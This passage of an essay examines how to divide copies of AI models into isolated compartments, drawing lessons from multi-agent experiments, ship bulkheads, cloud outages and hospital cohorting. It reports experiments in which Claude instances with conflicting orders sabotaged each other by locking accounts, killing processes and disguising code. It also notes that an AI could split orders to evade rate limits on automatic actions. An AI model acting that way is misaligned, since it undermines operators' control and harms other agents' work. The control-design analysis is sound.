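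Communication between agents also has drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because they duplicate background material, exchange messages and summarise results for each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 configurations, in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks made of sequential steps. An operator might lose nothing by keeping copies apart on such tasks.

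Agents that can talk to each other also don't always share the facts that matter. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among individual members. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

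The value of an open channel is therefore easy to overestimate. A copy that brings a discovery into a compartment where everyone already agrees on something else would be like the lone member with the decisive fact. An operator might do better to collect findings from all compartments in one place and have a single agent weigh them, provided that agent's conclusions are checked before they go back to the compartments.

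### Sharing a budget, a calendar and a shopping cart

Copies that don't communicate can also get in each other's way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with 30 automatic requests per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

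Paliskara and colleagues measured how much messages help when each agent in a team serves a different user and all the users depend on one limited resource. They compared silent teams, teams whose members could send messages, and a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Silent teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 7% of the best possible plan's value, teams that could send messages achieved 30%, and the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 2%, 12% and 32%. Messaging closed only a third to two fifths of the gap between the silent teams and the coordinator. In larger teams, most members also did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

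Blocking messages did no such damage in a simulated clinic, where 17 to 52 agents tried to get urgent patients into a full calendar. For four of the five models, teams that couldn't send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. With Opus 5, they succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for teams with messages. But all the agents could read the same calendar and patient notes, so they could still see what the others had done. Where agents share a good record, an operator can perhaps block direct messages with little loss in performance, but then needs to guard the record as the remaining channel between them.

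In a third environment, personal assistants filled a shared shopping cart or arranged a group booking, and one user had a special request. Silent teams rarely honoured it. Teams that could exchange messages did so about half as often as the coordinator, even though the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request. That agent often completed the order before reading its messages. When the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

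Agents sometimes needed only one piece of information in advance. In the fourth environment, four agents competed to get software repairs into a release before a deadline. Ordinary Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the possible value, while the coordinator achieved 92%. When every agent had the release manager's order of priority and a team lead announced which repair to drop, the teams achieved 97%. Opus 5 agents that had the order did about as well without a lead. An operator can give separated compartments such an order before closing the channels between them.

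These agents had different users and no common goal, so copies that all work for one employer might lose less by separation. A clan of a million also could not use the coordinator, because no single agent could read everything. The gap between silent teams and teams with messages is a better guide to what a group loses when a firebreak divides it. In these experiments, teams with messages sometimes did much better than silent teams and sometimes did worse.

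### Nobody's job to check the whole

Teams with a common goal have other problems. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either a single agent or a team of nine copies to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

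In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared a workspace but could not message each other. Software built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about how a team of the same copies will behave on another.

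Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and notice the harm. When they did notice it, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault was often outside their assigned part. In a statistical analysis, testing, noticing and fixing together accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the recommender results less well.

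The team tried a group chat for all nine agents and several forms of mutual review, but neither consistently brought the results back to those of a single agent. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone. All the models were versions of Claude, so other models may respond differently.

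Dividing a clan can create the same problem on a larger scale, as wartime laboratories found when they told staff only about their own part of a project. If the copies in each compartment see only their own task, none may notice that their combined output does harm. An operator can make one copy in each compartment responsible for the overall result and show it enough of the other compartments' work to judge that result. But a copy that sees widely and has authority over others is also a hub, and planted errors did the most damage at hubs. It may be safer to let such a copy read widely but restrict what it can change outside its own compartment.

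### Copies with conflicting orders

Copies don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic gave three instances of the same Claude model access to one machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew the others existed. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

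Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, though in some trials one agent first locked the others out. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

The agents had incompatible orders and were also unaware of each other. Anthropic describes no comparison in which only one of these was true, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the sabotage came from separation. The agents often reached truces once they realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Some then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Ignorance therefore probably made the conflict worse, although knowing about each other could not make their orders compatible. It seems sensible to tell copies that other compartments exist and to give them a way to report conflicting orders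 to a person, even if they can't contact the other compartments.

### Cooperation that groups choose to forgo

Some groups of copies avoid working together even when they can. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and never made it into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, so the experiment doesn't show which way of working produces the best result.

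Hanson argues that human societies often make a similar choice and benefit from it. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members had strong reasons to help each other. Industrial economies needed people who would move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Strong clans hindered this by favouring relatives and discouraging members from leaving. Industrial societies therefore weakened the clans, losing some cooperation but gaining flexibility and specialisation. Hanson considers this a large net gain.

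This reasoning leads him to predict that societies of emulations will be wary of closely cooperating clans. Copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do, so a firm that relied on a single clan could suffer worse nepotism and fill jobs with unsuitable copies.

The argument applies less well to a single company that runs copies of an AI model. Family clans reduced flexibility because people were tied to their relatives and home towns, whereas the company can give a copy a new job by changing its instructions. Poor matching would remain a problem, and the company would have to solve it by bringing in other models.

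## Compartments in ships and computing services

Shipbuilders have long divided hulls into compartments, and large computing services now divide their servers in much the same way. The records of ships and computing services cover more time and far larger populations than the experiments on AI agents. Servers are more like a clan than ships are, because thousands of them run one program and share its flaws. But water and software faults spread only along routes that are already open, while some isolated AI agents searched for new ones in 2026.

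### The Titanic

A bulkhead is a watertight wall inside a ship, usually running from one side to the other. Each flooded compartment makes the ship sit lower in the water, so designers decide how much flooding the hull must survive and space the bulkheads accordingly. The Titanic's 15 bulkheads divided it into 16 compartments. According to *Observations*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, it could float with any two compartments flooded, or any three of the four nearest the bow.

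In April 1912 an iceberg opened six compartments in a row on the Titanic. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Gradual Effect of the Damage* puts the damage about 10 feet above the keel. Ten minutes after the collision, the water stood about 14 feet above the keel in five of the six compartments, and its weight was pulling the bow down. Lawrence Beesley, a surviving passenger, explains in *Bulkheads and water-tight compartments* that the bulkheads went up only to the saloon deck in some places and to a lower deck in others, so when water reached the top of one, it flowed over and filled the next compartment. The British Government's *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'* (1912) gives the number of deaths as 1,490.

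The sinking combined a common-cause failure with a spreading one. The iceberg damaged six compartments at once, which no bulkhead between them could have prevented. Water then spread to undamaged compartments. The bulkheads were high enough while the ship floated level, but not after the bow sank, so each barrier became less effective as more compartments flooded.

The cost model doesn't show this effect because its leak rate stays constant, but a clan could easily have it. Suppose a small team of people reviews everything that passes between compartments. The team may catch nearly every bad message on an ordinary day but very few when five compartments fail together, which is when the barrier matters most.

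The ship was adequately built by the standards of its time. *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, found that the bulkheads exceeded the requirements of an 1894 committee, although further subdivision would probably have kept the ship afloat longer. Like Carlson and Doyle's forest, the hull suited the damage its designers expected. The inquiry also heard evidence, recorded in its *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation*, that a watertight deck might make a ship safer. Such a deck closes compartments at the top, so it would limit the spread of water between them but not the original damage.

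### Adding up the chances of survival

A rule that a ship must survive two flooded compartments ignores how likely a collision is to flood three. Since 2009, passenger ships have come under a probabilistic rule instead. The British guidance note *MGN 692 (M)* explains that this rule replaced older concepts such as floodable length, which limited the distance between bulkheads. Designers could use an earlier probabilistic method as an alternative from 1973, according to *MSIS42 Damage Stability*.

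The current rule measures safety by the chance that a ship survives a collision. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS chapter II-1 subdivision and damage stability regulations*, from the International Maritime Organization, calls this the attained subdivision index, *A*:

*A* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

Each term stands for one damage case, in which a collision floods a particular set of compartments. The chance that exactly those compartments flood is *p*, and the chance that the ship then survives is *s*. The total must reach a required minimum, *R*, which is higher for passenger ships that carry more people.

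Suppose that 60% of collisions flood one compartment, and the ship survives all of these. Another 30% flood two compartments, and it survives 80% of them. The other 10% flood three or more, and it survives 20% of them. Then *A* is 0.60 + 0.24 + 0.02, or 0.86. Making every two-compartment flood survivable would raise *A* to 0.92. All of the remaining risk would then come from collisions that flood three or more compartments, although these are only a tenth of all collisions.

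An operator could score a partition in the same way, by listing the sets of compartments that might fail together and estimating whether the clan could continue its work after losing each set. This would be better than asking only whether the clan can survive the loss of any one compartment. Common causes would again limit the score, since no partition can raise *A* above 0.95 if 5% of failures stop every copy at once. However, the ship rules take their probabilities from records of real collisions, and nobody has such records for clans.

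A total can also be good even when one rare case would be fatal. IMO's notes for cargo ships describe *A* as an objective measure that needs no fixed requirements alongside it. For passenger ships, however, IMO's *Revised Explanatory Notes* list a separate regulation with special stability requirements. An operator might similarly require the clan to survive certain failures, such as the loss of the compartment that holds the backups, whatever their estimated probability.

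### Walls that tip a ship and decks without walls

Beesley regretted that the Titanic had no lengthwise bulkheads, which would have stopped water from filling the whole width of a compartment. The Mauretania, a liner of the same period, had them. But such bulkheads can hold the water on one side, and a ship may then capsize with much less water aboard than would sink it upright. The tipping force grows with the weight of the water and its distance from the centre line.

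The Titanic may have shown this effect on a small scale. In *Testimony of Edward Wilding, cont*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, one of the ship's designers suggested that partitions on the port side had briefly held back water and caused the slight early lean to starboard. He stressed that this was only a theory. Like its sister ship the Mauretania, the Lusitania had coal bunkers along its sides. When a torpedo hit its starboard side in 1915, the ship leaned so heavily that the crew could not launch many of the lifeboats. It sank in 18 minutes, and about 1,200 people died.

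A clan can become lopsided if its compartments are divided by job. Suppose one compartment makes payments and another checks them. If the checkers fail, half the copies still work, but they send payments that nobody has checked. Mixing both jobs in every compartment would avoid this. The operator could also stop the payers whenever the checkers fail, much as a ship's crew may flood the undamaged side to bring the ship upright.

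The vehicle decks of car ferries usually run from bow to stern without a bulkhead, so that cars can drive on at one end and off at the other. In March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water ran onto the vehicle deck and the ferry capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. In September 1994 waves tore the bow visor off the Estonia in the Baltic, water flooded its vehicle deck, and 852 people died.

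Even shallow water is dangerous on an open deck because it runs to the lower side and makes the lean worse. This effect grows with the cube of the deck's width. A lengthwise wall down the middle cuts it to a quarter when water reaches both sides, because each half-width strip has an eighth of the original effect. But if water comes in on one side and can't reach the other, the wall keeps the weight on that side and can capsize the ship.

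Ferry companies left the vehicle decks open because barriers would have slowed every loading, while floods on those decks are rare. Operators of copied minds will be similarly tempted to let every copy edit one shared workspace. This saves time every day, and an operator may run such a workspace for years before a failure spreads through it to all the copies.

### Cells

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, took the bulkhead as its model for dividing computing services. *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes a method AWS teams have used for more than a decade. Engineers run many complete copies of a service, called cells, instead of one large service for everybody. Each cell has its own servers and database and handles a fixed group of customers. A thin layer called the router sends each request to the right cell, usually by looking at the customer's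 number. With ten cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

AWS describes the tradeoffs in choosing a cell's size but gives no formula for it. A cell has to be large enough for its biggest customer. Larger cells use spare capacity better and leave fewer cells to manage, while smaller cells affect fewer customers when they fail and are cheap enough to test at full load. AWS expects the best size to vary between services but says no service needs extremely large cells.

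Sharing lessons is not on this list because a server doesn't get better at its job by seeing what another has learned. Small compartments limit this sharing, which is their main drawback for copied minds. Compartments that suit a computing service are therefore probably smaller than those that suit a clan with the same failure rate.

AWS argues that dividing a service into *n* cells improves its average reliability. If each cell failed as often as the undivided service and took as long to repair, the average would stay the same, because there would be *n* times as many failures, each affecting 1/*n* of the customers. AWS says that engineers can test a cell of fixed size past its breaking point, which they can't afford to do with a whole service, and that they can repair a small cell faster. It offers no measurements of the improvement, but its argument about testing seems sound for copies.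 If all compartments are built alike, an operator can deliberately cause a failure in one full-sized test compartment and learn a good deal about the rest.

The router is the weak point because all the cells depend on it. AWS advises engineers to keep it as simple as possible and use it only to direct requests. If one cell needs something from another, the request should go back through the router. Cells should also continue working when the system that creates them and assigns customers to them is down. For a clan, this would mean that compartments keep their last valid instructions when they lose contact with the central scheduler.

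AWS also recommends releasing updates to one or a few cells at a time and reversing them at the first sign of trouble. Most cells then receive an update only after others have run it safely, so a faulty update should affect only a few.

### Overlapping groups

Amazon developed a variation, shuffle sharding, to protect its address directory service from attackers who flood a customer's site with traffic. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight servers. If engineers divide them into four fixed pairs, an attack on one customer takes down that customer's pair, and a quarter of all customers lose service. With shuffle sharding, each customer still gets a pair, but different pairs can share a server. There are eight choices for the first server and seven for the second, and the order doesn't matter, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs.

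If customers are spread evenly over the 28 pairs, an attack that takes down one pair cuts off only 1 in 28 customers. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 lose one of their two servers and 15 lose neither. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* points out that the method depends on the customers' software trying the second server when the first doesn't respond. That post gives 56 pairs because it counts each pair twice.

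The benefit grows quickly with the number of servers. AWS's directory service has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each customer's domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers.

This works because the harm comes from one customer's requests and reaches only the servers that handle them. If a fault could pass between any two servers that share a customer, the overlaps would let it spread further. In the eight-server example, every server shares a customer with each of the other seven, so one fault could reach all eight, whereas with four fixed pairs it would reach only two.

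Relatively few customers can connect a large system in this way. Suppose each of *m* customers gets four random servers out of 2,048. An average server belongs to 4*m*/2,048 groups, and each group connects it to three others. By the same reasoning as for the compartment reproduction number, a fault can spread widely once 12*m*/2,048 exceeds 1, which takes about 171 customers.

Whether overlapping groups are safe for copied minds depends on whether the copies remember earlier tasks. If each copy starts every task fresh, an operator could assign clients to overlapping sets of copies, and a client who sends a harmful document would disrupt few other clients. If the copies keep notes, a bad instruction in one client's file could spread through the overlapping groups to every copy. AWS allows this kind of overlapping assignment, called shuffle sharding, within a cell but not across cells, which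 should share nothing.

### Updates that reach everyone

The largest outages happened when something crossed the barriers. Companies rarely publish a detailed report on a fault that stayed in one cell, so readers can't judge from these outages how often barriers work. But they can use them to find the channels that engineers overlooked or left open on purpose.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to computers running its software. The file made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Customers had been able to delay new versions of the program itself, which could limit the spread of a faulty version. They could not delay the data files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since released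 these files in stages.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), its servers use a file that lists the features they use to recognise bots. A database change added duplicate entries to the file, which doubled its size. The software that read it had room for 200 features, normally used about 60, and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. The file reached every machine in the network within minutes. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

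Engineers had been changing the database gradually. A program produced a new file every five minutes, and at first the file was bad only if the program used a part of the database that they had already changed. But each file then went to the entire network, so the gradual change still affected all of it. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network kept failing and recovering, which led Cloudflare's staff to suspect an attack.

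Cloudflare distributed the file quickly because bots change their tactics quickly, but even a short delay might have contained the failure. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers saw the first errors. If each new file had gone to a small group of servers five minutes before the rest, that test could have stopped the file from spreading, and the rest of the network would have had slightly older information about bots.

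The outage also gives some evidence about the effect of running different software versions. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the same file reached both. Customers on the new version got error pages. The old version kept running but rated every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned real people away, while sites that ignored the rating were unaffected. During the outage, engineers reduced the damage by switching two services to the older software. An operator might keep an earlier model available for the same purpose. However, wrong answers can be harder to notice than a crash, so the version that keeps running is not always the safer one.

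Cloudflare later began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which its blog describes as a response to its last two global outages. One of its first planned remedies was more global switches for turning features off. These switches are valuable in an emergency, but each one is also a path by which a fault could reach every machine.

### Three updaters and one plan

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to a carefully divided system that managed the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. One program regularly wrote a plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program applied the plans, each in a separate group of data centres, so that the system would keep working if one or two copies failed.

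One of the three updaters became unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was the newest before it started, and did not check again. Meanwhile, a second updater applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow updater then replaced the newer plan with its old one, and the second updater deleted that plan while it was in use. This left the database's main address with an empty entry, which none of the three updaters could repair. Staff restored the entry by hand more than two and a half hours later.

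The three updaters ran in separate places, but each could overwrite or delete the others' work, so having more than one made this particular failure possible. An operator who puts three supervising copies in separate compartments but lets them all edit one list of instructions would have the same problem.

The failure then spread to services that relied on the database. Rented servers already running stayed up, but customers couldn't start new ones. When the database returned, the system that manages the physical servers had to re-register so many of them that the registrations expired before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited new work and restarted parts of the system, and full recovery took until the following afternoon.

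Reopening a channel can therefore cause a second failure. Compartments that have been separated for a week may have a week of messages and lessons waiting for each other. An operator should probably let these through slowly to avoid overload and because some may contain the original fault.

AWS's regions are supposed to be separate, and most of the damage did stay in Northern Virginia. But some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift in every region use a login service in Northern Virginia. Amazon's customer support system could work around an account database that gave no answer, but this one gave wrong answers, and the support system locked out legitimate users. A compartment of copied minds is also more likely to send out bad work than to fall silent, so a plan for its failure needs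 to cover bad work as well as lost contact.

### When the rescue spreads the failure

The biggest outage of 2026 came on 12 November, when Microsoft's email service failed for millions of users. Traffic data in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) show that it lasted almost 18 hours. Companies that sell Microsoft's services said it lasted over 24 hours, according to Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026).

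Microsoft (2026) found a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of its gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email service. Under heavy load, the defect made a server stop responding. The load was high that day because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with all three.

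As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others. According to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, this overloaded working servers, and repeated connection attempts by users' software complicated the recovery. The servers shared the defect, but it didn't strike them all at once. Traffic redirected from each failed server helped trigger it in the next. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a system meant to contain such failures had also failed.

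Redistributing work from failed groups of servers can make the remaining groups fail too. Suppose *n* equal groups each run at a share *u* of their capacity. If *k* groups fail and the others take over their work, each remaining group runs at *nu*/(*n* − *k*), which exceeds full capacity once *k* is greater than *n*(1 − *u*). Ten groups at 70% can lose three, leaving the others at full capacity, but losing a fourth pushes the load to 117%, and all of them may fail. Without redistribution, losing four groups would cut off 40% of customers and leave the other 60% unaffected.

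AWS did not design its cells to take over each other's work. An operator of copied minds has an extra reason to be careful about moving work between compartments, because work from a failed compartment may include the document that caused the failure, and the copies that receive it have the same weakness. Leaving the work in a queue until someone has looked at it would delay it, but would keep the failure from spreading this way.

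Some companies now limit how much an automatic action can change. After its outage, AWS began adding a limit on how much capacity its traffic-balancing system can remove when servers appear unhealthy. In February 2026 a Cloudflare cleanup program treated an empty value as an order to remove everything, and it withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it. Haranas reports that Cloudflare then promised better monitoring for unusually widespread changes. An operator could likewise prevent any automatic action from stopping, moving or updating more than one compartment an hour. That limit would have slowed the cleanup program, which was not built to get around limits, but a copied mind that wanted to affect more compartments could do so by splitting one order into several smaller ones.

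## Keeping patients, pupils and staff in separate groups

Hospitals, care homes and schools try to contain infections by cohorting, which means keeping people in fixed groups and limiting contact between the groups. A hospital may group patients by exposure, for example by putting everyone who carries the same bacterium in one ward, but it must first know who is affected. A school usually groups pupils by convenience, because a class already shares a room and a timetable. This can be done before anyone knows who is infected, but it only limits how far an infection can spread.

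People have their own reasons to cross a barrier. Nurses take second jobs, and pupils go home to brothers and sisters in other classes.

### Nurses who visit every room

Putting patients in separate rooms achieves little if one nurse visits them all. According to *Limiting the Spread of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria in Low-to-Middle-Income Countries*, cohorting is meant to stop bacteria from passing between patients on the hands of staff or through their surroundings. A hospital therefore has to divide its staff as well as its patients.

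*Effectiveness of Hospital-Wide Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Infection Control Policies* simulated keeping hospital staff and patients in separate groups to limit the spread of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Hiring more staff prevented few infections as long as anyone could treat any patient. Assigning staff to fixed patients helped, but infections fell sharply only once about 70% of staff in intensive care, 85% in surgical wards and 90% in short-stay medical wards kept to their own patients. When each worker saw only one patient a day, new infections fell by 53% to 84%, depending on the ward.

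A few roaming workers can therefore undo much of the benefit of separation. In a clan, a roaming worker might be a specialist copy that advises every compartment or a reviewer that checks their work. Like the shared components behind several computing outages, such a copy is easy to overlook because it doesn't belong to any one compartment.

Grouping by exposure can also spread infection if the hospital doesn't yet know who is infected. *The impact of testing and infection prevention and control strategies* modelled English hospitals in which patients with suspected COVID-19 waited just over a day for their test results. If they waited together, infected patients passed the virus to uninfected ones. Perfectly isolating each suspected patient would have prevented about 24% of all transmissions in the hospital.

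*Isolation of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) patients in cohorted wards* (van Dijk, van Netten and colleagues, 2021) explains that Dutch hospitals put confirmed patients together partly because they lacked single rooms and protective equipment. An operator of copied minds should isolate each suspect copy separately, which is usually possible.

### Israel's campaign against a resistant bacterium

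In 2006 a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resistant to carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, spread through Israel's hospitals, and local measures failed to stop it. By the end of March 2007 the outbreak had affected 1,275 patients in 27 hospitals (Schwaber and colleagues, *Containment of a country-wide outbreak of carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae in Israeli hospitals*, 2011). That month the health ministry ordered hospitals across the country to keep carriers in separate wards with their own staff. It also appointed a task force to supervise the hospitals.

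Before the campaign, patients were catching the bacterium in hospital at a monthly rate of 55.5 cases per 100,000 patient-days. By May 2008 the rate had fallen 79%, to 11.7.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to separation. The hospitals began several measures together, under a task force that pressed them to comply, and there was no similar group of hospitals without these measures for comparison. Outbreaks can also fade by themselves, so a campaign that starts near the peak may look more effective than it is. Schwaber and colleagues did find that hospitals that followed the isolation rules more closely contained transmission better, but those hospitals may have been more careful in other ways too.

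Later figures make it less likely that the outbreak faded on its own. *Trends in antimicrobial resistance in Israel, 2014–2017* reports that resistance in Israel was broadly similar to that in southern Europe, except that carbapenem resistance in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the campaign had targeted, was markedly lower. But by then the country had also added a reference laboratory and a national programme to limit antibiotic use.

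Smaller studies have the same difficulty. The Greek haematology unit in *Containing Carbapenemase-producing Klebsiella pneumoniae in an endemic setting* reduced bloodstream infections with a package of six measures, including dedicated nurses. A hospital in Jerusalem added its measures in steps, which made their effects easier to separate. Infection Control Today reports that the share of positive screening tests there changed significantly after cohorting began, though the earlier measures may still have been taking effect. An operator who wants to know which measures work should introduce them one at a time, or in different compartments.

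### Care homes that share staff

In early 2020, COVID-19 broke out at a nursing home in Kirkland, Washington. Of the next four homes with outbreaks, two had received patients from it and two shared staff with it. Chen, Chevalier and Long (2021), in *Nursing home staff networks and COVID-19*, studied how common such links were across the United States.

They used location data from smartphones, which typically reported their position every ten minutes. American regulators had restricted visits to nursing homes on 13 March 2020, so a phone that spent an hour or more inside one after that date probably belonged to an employee or contractor. The team found 501,503 such phones in the following 11 weeks. About 5% of them also spent an hour in at least one other home, which connected the average home with about seven others.

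Chen and colleagues then compared 6,337 homes in 22 states, allowing for differences in size, location, residents and official quality ratings. Homes with more connections had more cases, as did homes linked to well-connected homes. The team attributed 49% of residents' cases to staff moving between homes. The quality ratings did not predict cases, so inspecting each home separately would have missed much of the risk.

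The exact percentage is uncertain. The first version of the study gave 44%, with an average of 15 connections per home instead of seven. Connected homes may also resemble each other in ways the data don't show. For example, they may pay so little that their staff need second jobs, and they might then have outbreaks for that reason even if no infection passed between them.

To test this, the team looked at the timing of first outbreaks in Florida, Colorado and Connecticut. A home's chance of a first case in a given week averaged about 7%, and it was 2.5 percentage points higher for each connected home that had its first case two weeks earlier. Connections to homes with a first case in the same week made no difference. If connected homes had outbreaks merely because they were alike, those outbreaks should have tended to coincide. The delay suggests that the virus was travelling between them.

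An operator could use the same test to tell a spreading failure from a common-cause one. If failures reach connected compartments after a delay, closing the channels should help. If compartments fail together whether or not they are connected, the operator should look for a shared trigger. The test is less reliable when failures spread within seconds, because the delay may be too short to see.

*Connectivity between long-term care homes and subsequent SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect, using phone data from 179 homes around Toronto. Each additional connection raised the odds of an outbreak by 8%, but the plausible range in the main analysis ran from no effect to a 17% increase. Connections did not clearly affect the size of outbreaks, but homes with more private rooms had smaller ones.

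The household epidemic model treats spread within a group separately from spread between groups. Restricting shared staff reduces the number of groups that a failure enters. Limiting the damage inside a group takes other measures, such as separate rooms for patients or checks on what each copy accepts from its neighbours.

### Small groups in schools

English schools called their groups bubbles. A bubble could have no more than 15 pupils when some year groups returned in June 2020, but bubbles grew when all pupils returned in September. Most primary schools treated a class as one bubble. Most secondary schools used a whole year group so that pupils could still take specialist subjects, as Powell, Ireland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Secondary attack rates in primary and secondary school bubbles*.

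Simulations had supported dividing pupils into groups. In *An examination of school reopening strategies during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, two separate groups were enough to keep infections among children below a 5% closure threshold for six months if 0.1% of the population was infected at the start. *Model-driven mitigation measures for reopening schools during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that two groups attending on alternate days or weeks greatly reduced the risk of outbreaks in primary schools but were not enough in secondary schools. Part of that benefit presumably came from keeping half the pupils at home at a time, which year-group bubbles did not do.

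The virus seldom spread far in schools. *SARS-CoV-2 Circulation in the School Setting* combined 15 studies covering 112,622 people who had contact with an infected person at school, and estimated that about 2.5% of contacts caught the virus. The highest figure, 13.5%, came from an outbreak at a high school in Jerusalem. These low rates don't show that fixed groups worked, because schools used other precautions at the same time.

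Powell and colleagues tested pupils and staff from 14 English bubbles that schools had sent home in November and December 2020. They estimated that the first case had infected 10% of the other pupils in primary bubbles (six of 60) and 4% in secondary ones (four of 102). These numbers are small, and only a third of the people in the bubbles took part. Where the team could compare the virus's genes, three of five infected contacts had a different strain from the first case and must have caught it elsewhere.

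Some pupils were probably infected at home. Seven of the eight infected secondary pupils had another infected person in their household, and more than half of those families thought someone other than the pupil had been infected first. A family with children in two year groups connects two bubbles that never meet at school. Sending a bubble home didn't necessarily isolate its members either. *Feasibility and acceptability of daily testing at school* cites evidence that as few as 11% of contacts without symptoms may have followed the isolation rules.

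### When one case sends everyone home

Bubbles made it easy to decide whom to isolate, but the larger the bubble, the more healthy pupils had to stay home after a case. In a year group of 240 pupils, one case would send home 239 others if the whole year formed a single bubble, but only 29 if it were split into eight classes of 30 that didn't mix.

Larger bubbles also have more cases. Let each pupil have a 1 in 500 chance of testing positive in a given week. The chance that a bubble of *n* pupils has at least one case is then

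1 − 0.998ⁿ

The chance of being sent home in a given week is 5.8% for a class of 30 and 38% for a year group of 240. On average, the school sends home 14 of the 240 pupils a week if it closes single classes, and 92 if it closes the whole year group. The number of cases that start the closures is the same either way, about one every two weeks.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the size of the group. The rapid tests that English schools used from March 2021 gave a false positive about three times in 10,000. If every pupil takes two tests a week for seven weeks, the chance of at least one false positive is 12% in a class of 30 and 64% in a year group of 240. The schools limited the damage by following up positive results with a more accurate laboratory test.

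Schools often sent home less than a full year group. The average group sent home was 6–7% of a secondary school's pupils on 22 October, according to FE News' *Attendance in education and early years settings during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020), whereas a full year group would be 20% in a school with five equal ones. Even so, the education magazine Tes reported that up to 301,000 pupils were isolating on 5 November because of possible contact with a case. A week later, 64% of state secondary schools had pupils at home for this reason, according to Education Business' *Number of schools with self isolating pupils surges*.

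Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of lateral flow testing strategies on within-school SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, simulated a school with five year groups of 200 pupils over a seven-week half-term. They set the rate of infection from outside the school so that 10% of pupils would catch the virus if the school sent the whole year group home after each case, and then simulated other responses.

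| Response to a case | Pupils infected | School days lost per pupil |
|---|---|---|
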